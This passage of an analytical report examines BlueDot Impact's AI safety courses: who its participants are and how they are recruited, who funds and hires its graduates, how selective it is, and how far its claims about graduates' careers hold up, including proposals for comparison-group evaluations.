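The most detailed figures on how participants found BlueDot come from its March 2024 AI alignment course. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reported that 20% of accepted participants had heard of the course through the EA community and 15% through 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of EA. At least a third thus came through EA channels in the same year that BlueDot asked donors to fund training for decision-makers. The share could be higher, because Jones listed the source of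 another 20% only as "generic" referrals. However, some people who heard about the course through EA may not have been part of the EA community themselves.

Acceptance rates differed even more. BlueDot accepted 58% of applicants from 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, a forum where users have long discussed AI risk, but only 14% of those from LinkedIn advertisements. With such different rates, a course can advertise widely and still admit much the same kind of people. Reviewers did not take the source into account, but Jones suspected that applicants from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong were accepted more often because they were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety and to have thought about their path to impact.

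The LinkedIn recruits did poorly once admitted. A third dropped out, compared with 17% of all participants, and none produced a high-quality project or earned a facilitator's recommendation. But there were very few of them, and the advertisements may have been the problem. Jones's preliminary analysis suggested that BlueDot's LinkedIn spending was at least ten times as cost-effective in the next round.

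BlueDot was already leaning towards professionals, who attended 7.6 sessions of its course on average, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates. The course had also admitted a few high-school pupils as an experiment, and they averaged 4.5 sessions.

BlueDot does not seem to have published a comparable breakdown for 2025 or 2026. It now describes its courses as for "professionals worldwide", and its sitemap lists an interview with someone who left financial technology for AI safety. This shows whom BlueDot is trying to attract, but not what share of its participants come from outside EA.

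### Who funds and who hires

BlueDot's main funder has stayed the same. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with long-standing ties to EA, has supported BlueDot since 2022. It is now called Coefficient Giving, according to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which it grew. Open Philanthropy also renamed the team responsible for these grants from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority.

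Open Philanthropy changed its description of BlueDot later than BlueDot changed its own. Open Philanthropy still described the courses as helping people "increase the impact of their careers" for the 2023 and 2024 grants. By the time of the largest grant, Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, described BlueDot's mission as building a workforce.

| Grant | Amount | How the funder classed or described it |
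|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | EA community growth |
| June 2023 | $388,890 | Courses to increase the impact of careers |
| July 2023 | $1,542,364 | Courses to increase the impact of careers |
| August 2024 | $4,977,548, later changed to $2,468,511 | Courses to increase the impact of careers |
| 2025 | $25,649,888 over three years | A workforce to navigate transformative AI |

The lower figure for 2024 comes from Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, which reproduces the funder's record of a change in February 2025. The five grants total $32.1 million with that figure and $34.6 million with the original one. In its post on the startup studio, BlueDot Impact said it had raised $34 million since 2022. So one funder with roots in EA had provided nearly all its money up to then, including during the years when BlueDot stopped sounding like an EA organisation. The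 total has since risen to $71 million, and BlueDot's About page does not name the donors.

EA institutions still treat BlueDot as part of the movement. In August 2026, the Opportunities Board on the movement's website advertised a job leading BlueDot's technical safety course and listed "Direct/increased engagement with EA" among the job's benefits. The board has also given the same label to BlueDot's two-hour introduction to AI. The board chooses these labels, though, and BlueDot may have had no say in them.

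Employers could undo much of the widening. Hiring managers want people who care deeply about AI risk, and people can care about it without having heard of EA. But for its 2026 panel on generalists, BlueDot Impact wrote that the way into these jobs is "largely informal" and that people mostly get them through referrals and "ecosystem fluency". The agenda included the question "am I EA-fluent enough", so BlueDot evidently expected its audience to worry about this. Outsiders can still get in, as two of the three panellists had. Joping Chai worked in Singapore's Public Service Division before joining Apollo Research, and Yordanos Asmare spent over a decade in talent and operations at venture capital firms, startups and NGOs before joining FAR.AI.

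BlueDot could teach outsiders to sound like insiders, which would help them get hired but lose some of the benefit of having outsiders. It could instead persuade employers to judge outside experience on its merits, which would be harder but would do more to widen the field.

### How selective to be

Li-Lian Ang, BlueDot's first hire, has argued for a broader audience. In the 2025 Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang*, Ang discusses how BlueDot tries to reduce exclusion, elitism and echo chambers in AI safety. Ang also covers dangers including bioweapons and surveillance states in that episode, and cyber attacks and job losses in Future of Life Institute's *Defense in Depth*. Few people understand all of these well, and alignment researchers are not the obvious experts on unemployment. In 2021, one participant had already complained that the AI safety community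 was too insular and needed more contact with other disciplines.

Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded BlueDot with Erwan, drew a different lesson from the Cambridge reading group, which had let anyone in and ended up serving neither beginners nor experts. Bernardi advised choosing an audience, excluding others where necessary and giving them something else to attend. Bernardi also pointed out that a short course cannot supply basic professional skills, so an undergraduate who lacks them will still lack them at the end.

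Ang and Bernardi mostly address different questions. BlueDot can serve many professions and still group similar people for discussion, as EA Cambridge did by technical background in 2021. A beginners' course can take almost anyone if it is clearly labelled as one. AI Safety Montréal invites "Professionals from any field, technical or not" to its *AGI Strategy course*, a local version of BlueDot's, and tells people who are unsure whether it suits them to apply anyway. It also describes the course as an introduction, the sort of label Bernardi recommended.

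Serving a broader audience means leaving out some content. At one point BlueDot removed agent foundations, a mathematical and rather philosophical branch of alignment research, from its alignment course. Most newcomers will not miss it, but the few who might have become good at it now have to find it elsewhere. One reader of Bernardi's advice was tempted to start a separate course for people who had followed AI safety for years.

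Strict selection only helps if BlueDot can tell who is promising, and in March 2024 it mostly could not. Jones found that 14% of the applicants it rated most highly went on to submit a high-quality project, compared with 12% of other participants. But facilitators recommended 11% of the top-rated group, compared with 5% of the others. A fifth of the participants Jones classed as strong had received only a neutral rating when they applied. That figure understates how often the application process overlooked strong participants, because a top rating was itself enough to class someone as strong. Jones also looked up some rejected applicants and thought BlueDot should probably have taken them.

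Projects are a poor way to judge senior people. PhD students produced high-quality projects at a rate of 27%, compared with 6% for postdocs and professors. Some busy participants told BlueDot that they were already doing this kind of work in their jobs, and one who worked in national security could not share a project. If BlueDot selected for good projects, it would end up with more PhD students and fewer of the officials it says it wants.

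Jones described an unresolved debate at BlueDot over whether admissions should aim to accept every good applicant or to exclude every weak one. BlueDot had largely had no choice because it was short of facilitators, but it has since eased the shortage by hiring teaching fellows. For the courses, it makes sense to err on the side of admitting people. A wrong admission wastes little money, since BlueDot expected a place to cost about £550 in 2024, although an unprepared participant can also spoil the discussion for the rest of the group. It makes more sense to be selective with career transition grants, which average about $63,000, more than 80 times the cost of a course place. By that stage, BlueDot also has far more information about applicants than an application form.

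## What the evidence shows about participants' careers

Projects and facilitators' recommendations are only rough guides to what people do after a course. In 2024, BlueDot studied careers directly by tracing the people it had offered places on its alignment course two years earlier. It does not seem to have published a comparable study since.

### The 2022 cohort

BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for the 2022 course and offered places to 342 people. It estimated from their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and stated plans that 18 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, it searched online for "signs of AI safety-motivated work" by all 342 and surveyed alumni. It concluded that 123 now worked on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than at the start.

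BlueDot then sorted the 105 by what they had written when they applied. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career and had either other plans or none. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 went on to do, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them were redirected entrants, meaning they probably would not work in AI safety without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans to enter it. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, which makes them accelerated entrants.

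BlueDot says 37% work on AI safety, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. More importantly, it writes in the body of the post that "most of the 20" would otherwise be elsewhere, then counts all 20 in its conclusion. "Most" could mean as few as 11. The 105 is a difference between two totals, so it equals the number of newcomers only if all of the original 18 stayed in the field. The 342 is the number of offers, and some people presumably never turned up. BlueDot did not track attendance in 2022, so it can't say how much of the course the 123 took.

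The course cost about £150,000, or £440 per student. That is about £1,430 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20 redirected entrants. If only 11 people were redirected, the cost is £13,700 each, still less than a quarter of the lowest salary in a 2025 BlueDot job advert (£60,000). An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor, estimated that 5–10% of its participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at $12,000–30,000 each. BlueDot's 20 redirected entrants are 6% of its cohort and cost somewhat less each, though not all of them are researchers.

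The full cost of bringing someone into the field is higher. If all 342 people spent 40 hours on the course, they spent seven or eight working years on it in total. Some graduates also needed a fellowship or a grant before they found a job. BlueDot Impact's own costs rose to £1,200 per student in 2023, by its estimate, and it expected them to fall to £550 in 2024. If the course redirected the same share of students at those prices, each redirected entrant would cost about £20,500 in 2023 and £9,400 in 2024.

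### What the 85 gained

BlueDot does not say how much sooner the 85 accelerated entrants found their roles, and the value of the course depends heavily on this. As a hypothetical example, suppose that only work done before the end of 2027 matters, and that the 20 redirected entrants all started at the beginning of 2023. They would contribute 100 years of work between them. The 85 would add the following:

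| Average time gained (hypothetical) | Extra work from the 85 | Share of the course's total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 years | 7% |
| 6 months | 43 years | 30% |
| 12 months | 85 years | 46% |
| 24 months | 170 years | 63% |

If the 85 accelerated entrants started one month early, nearly all the benefit comes from the 20 redirected entrants, so BlueDot's uncertainty about whether there were really 20 matters a great deal. If the 85 started about 14 months early, the two groups contribute equally. Acceleration also counts for more when time is short. If the cut-off were 2042 instead of 2027, the redirected entrants could contribute up to 400 years of work, while getting 85 people in a year early would add only 85.

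### Who would have come anyway

BlueDot had no comparison group, so it could not observe what similar people did without the course. Everyone in the study had applied for a course on AI alignment, and most of those who later entered the field had already said they wanted to. The field was also growing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the course and the follow-up, and many people who had ignored AI risk began to think about it. Some of the 20 might have changed their plans then even without BlueDot.

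The survey is weak evidence on this point. People who like their new career may give a course too much credit for it, and BlueDot did not report how many alumni replied. The application forms are better evidence, because applicants filled them in before they knew how their careers would turn out. But someone who had no plans in January 2022 might have made the same career change without the course.

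Other programmes have the same problem. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined how 17 AI safety talent programmes, including BlueDot, measure their results. Thomas-Walters reported that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants, and that only two had given a response rate for the survey behind their claims. At MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field without a programme. BlueDot's courses pay no stipend, so everyone who takes a course is willing to do it unpaid.

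BlueDot's study followed participants, so it also could not show whether employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was a finalist and what they would have done without this candidate.

### A test BlueDot could run

Rejected applicants would make a useful comparison group. Programmes score their applicants, but the scores are too imprecise to separate people close to the admission line. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that one of the two strongest had initially been rated "below average". A regression discontinuity design would therefore compare people just above the line with people just below it. If those above it enter AI safety much more often, the course is probably the reason.

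Thomas-Walters proposed counting the applicants who work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Their jobs are mostly visible on LinkedIn. The organisation should publish its definitions and planned analysis in advance so that it can't choose a flattering definition later. The person classifying the jobs should not know who got a place.

The 2022 cohort is too small to measure the course's effect this way. BlueDot turned down only 108 people, and some of them may have taken a later course or read the curriculum on their own, which would make the course look less useful than it was. Suppose the course raised the share entering the field from 30% to 36%, an effect about as large as the redirection BlueDot claims. A simple comparison would need about 960 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and a comparison at the admission line would need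 more. Most AI safety programmes would have to pool their data to reach that size, but BlueDot now trains thousands of people a year and could probably run the study alone.

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, objected that comparing applicants at the admission cutoff doesn't measure a programme's effect on its best participants. In this person's experience, the three best participants in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. That is plausible for a student who has read about AI risk for years, but less so for a senior engineer who has never thought about it, and BlueDot particularly wants people like that engineer.

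A lottery would avoid this problem. BlueDot has run courses monthly since 2025, so it could admit everyone it wants to and draw lots to decide who starts now and who starts in eight months. That is long enough for a six-week course and the six months after it, which is the period BlueDot uses in its claim about graduates. The lottery would include the strongest applicants and measure acceleration directly. However, half of them would have to wait, which is a real drawback if their work can only matter in the next few years. Comparing past applicants delays nobody, so BlueDot could start with that. ML4Good responded to Thomas-Walters by publishing an impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

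### A thousand graduates, or hundreds

BlueDot Impact has since published larger numbers with much less detail. In 2025 it wrote that around 1,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs", and it repeated this in job adverts. The later claims come from its profile on a job board, its *Technical AI Safety* course page and its homepage.

| Date | Claim | People trained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Around 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs | About 5,000 |
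| Spring 2026 | "Hundreds" at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute | Over 7,000 |
| November 2026 | "100s" working on making AI go well | Over 10,000 |
| November 2026 | 25% of graduates get impactful roles within six months | Over 10,000 |

The 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs" probably weren't all working full-time on AI safety. In late 2025 BlueDot Impact thought only about 2,000 people in the world were, so its graduates would have had to make up half of them. "High-impact jobs" probably includes jobs in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches. The 1,000 may also include people who already had such a job when they took the course, as 18 people did in 2022.

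By November 2026 BlueDot had trained twice as many people, yet it claimed only "100s" working on making AI go well. A narrower definition of that work is a more likely explanation than people leaving it. If "100s" means fewer than 1,000, it is less than 10% of everyone BlueDot has trained, compared with 36% of the 2022 cohort. The comparison is a little unfair, since many recent graduates have had only a few months to find a job and BlueDot now recruits from a wider audience. But in 2024 BlueDot expected its improved courses to do better than the 2022 one, and nothing it has published since shows that they did.

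The 25% is hard to reconcile with the "100s". Longterm Wiki's copy of BlueDot's homepage from March 2026 lists over 6,000 alumni, and a quarter of 6,000 is 1,500. Either the 25% describes a smaller group, such as recent graduates who answered a survey, or "impactful roles" covers much more than working to make AI go well. A three-month fellowship might count, or an engineering job on an AI company's product team. BlueDot does not define the term or say which graduates it followed, and Thomas-Walters criticised it for this. People therefore can't use the 25% to estimate how likely they are to find a job after a course, let alone how much the course would help.

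BlueDot has published more careful figures on how its courses run. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 50% of participants completed a project, up from 36% in the March course, and that reviewers rated 56% of submitted projects high-quality, up from 42%. Attendance at the eighth session fell slightly, from 71% to 67%. But the titles listed on BlueDot's blog between April and November 2026 do not include a new study of careers. BlueDot may well have the data, since its mid-2025 advert for a *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist* made tracking "graduate impact" part of the job.

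### Targets and totals

BlueDot has set itself several public targets since 2024. The later ones appear in the governance advert and another of its 2025 job adverts.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Train about 3,000 people in 2024 | 3,500 |
| Train about 5,000 people in 2025 | No total published, but probably under half |
| Design 5–10 new courses in 2025 | Four main courses on offer in November 2026 |
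| Raise $30 million in 2025 | $25 million |
| Place 1,000 people in high-impact roles in 2025 | No result published |
| Train about 100,000 people a year by 2027 through an introductory course | No result published |

The estimate for 2025 comes from BlueDot's running totals. The yearly figures on the BlueDot Impact About page add up to 4,800 people by the end of 2024, and the homepage listed "over 6,000" in March 2026. If "over 6,000" meant fewer than 7,000, BlueDot added at most about 2,200 people in those 15 months. The homepage may have been out of date, and BlueDot spent part of 2025 replacing its courses. Growth then picked up sharply, and the total reached about 10,000 by September 2026.

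The target of 100,000 a year was for Future of AI, a two-hour introduction, so even meeting it would be weak evidence about participants' careers. BlueDot's total of 10,000 seems to cover only the courses that people take in groups.

BlueDot came fairly close to its financial targets and beat its 2024 enrolment target. Its target of placing 1,000 people in a year was the closest to what it wants to achieve, but the public can't tell whether BlueDot came near to meeting it.

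### What the main funder has found

Coefficient Giving, BlueDot's main funder, has its own evidence that programmes like BlueDot's change careers. Asya, a grantmaker on its capacity-building (field-building) team, described a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When they listed the four biggest influences on their careers, without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by the careers service 80,000 Hours (20%).

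Only five people, or 2%, named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, as BlueDot's course was then called. Six named MATS, which had also started recently. Many respondents had probably chosen their careers before either existed, and a course can help someone without being one of the four biggest influences on their life. The 25% for university groups may also include some of BlueDot's influence, because about 100 student groups were running their own versions of its courses by 2024. Still, the survey is much better evidence of university groups' influence than of BlueDot's.

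It also leaves out people who went through these programmes and then did something else, so it can't show how often the programmes work. Adding up the successes that different programmes report wouldn't give a reliable total either, because several programmes may count the same person. For example, three could each count Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS. According to Asya, Kidd took an early version of BlueDot's course, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, joined the MATS pilot and attended a workshop in Berkeley.

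Asya's impression is that programmes and events, especially in-person ones, often lead people who have followed the subject online in a more detached way to take a career change seriously. This supports BlueDot's move into residential programmes more than the online courses that most of its 10,000 alumni took. Asya also accepts that this kind of work can do harm, for example by misrepresenting important ideas or giving influence to people who make the field worse. BlueDot does not adjust its counts of graduates in good jobs for such harm.

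In a comment on Thomas-Walters's post, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results, and expected that it had done the same for other large grantees. If so, its $25.6 million grant to BlueDot in 2025 may rest on better evidence than the public has. But a funder only has to decide whether BlueDot is a better use of money than the alternatives, which it can do without knowing how many graduates would have entered the field anyway.
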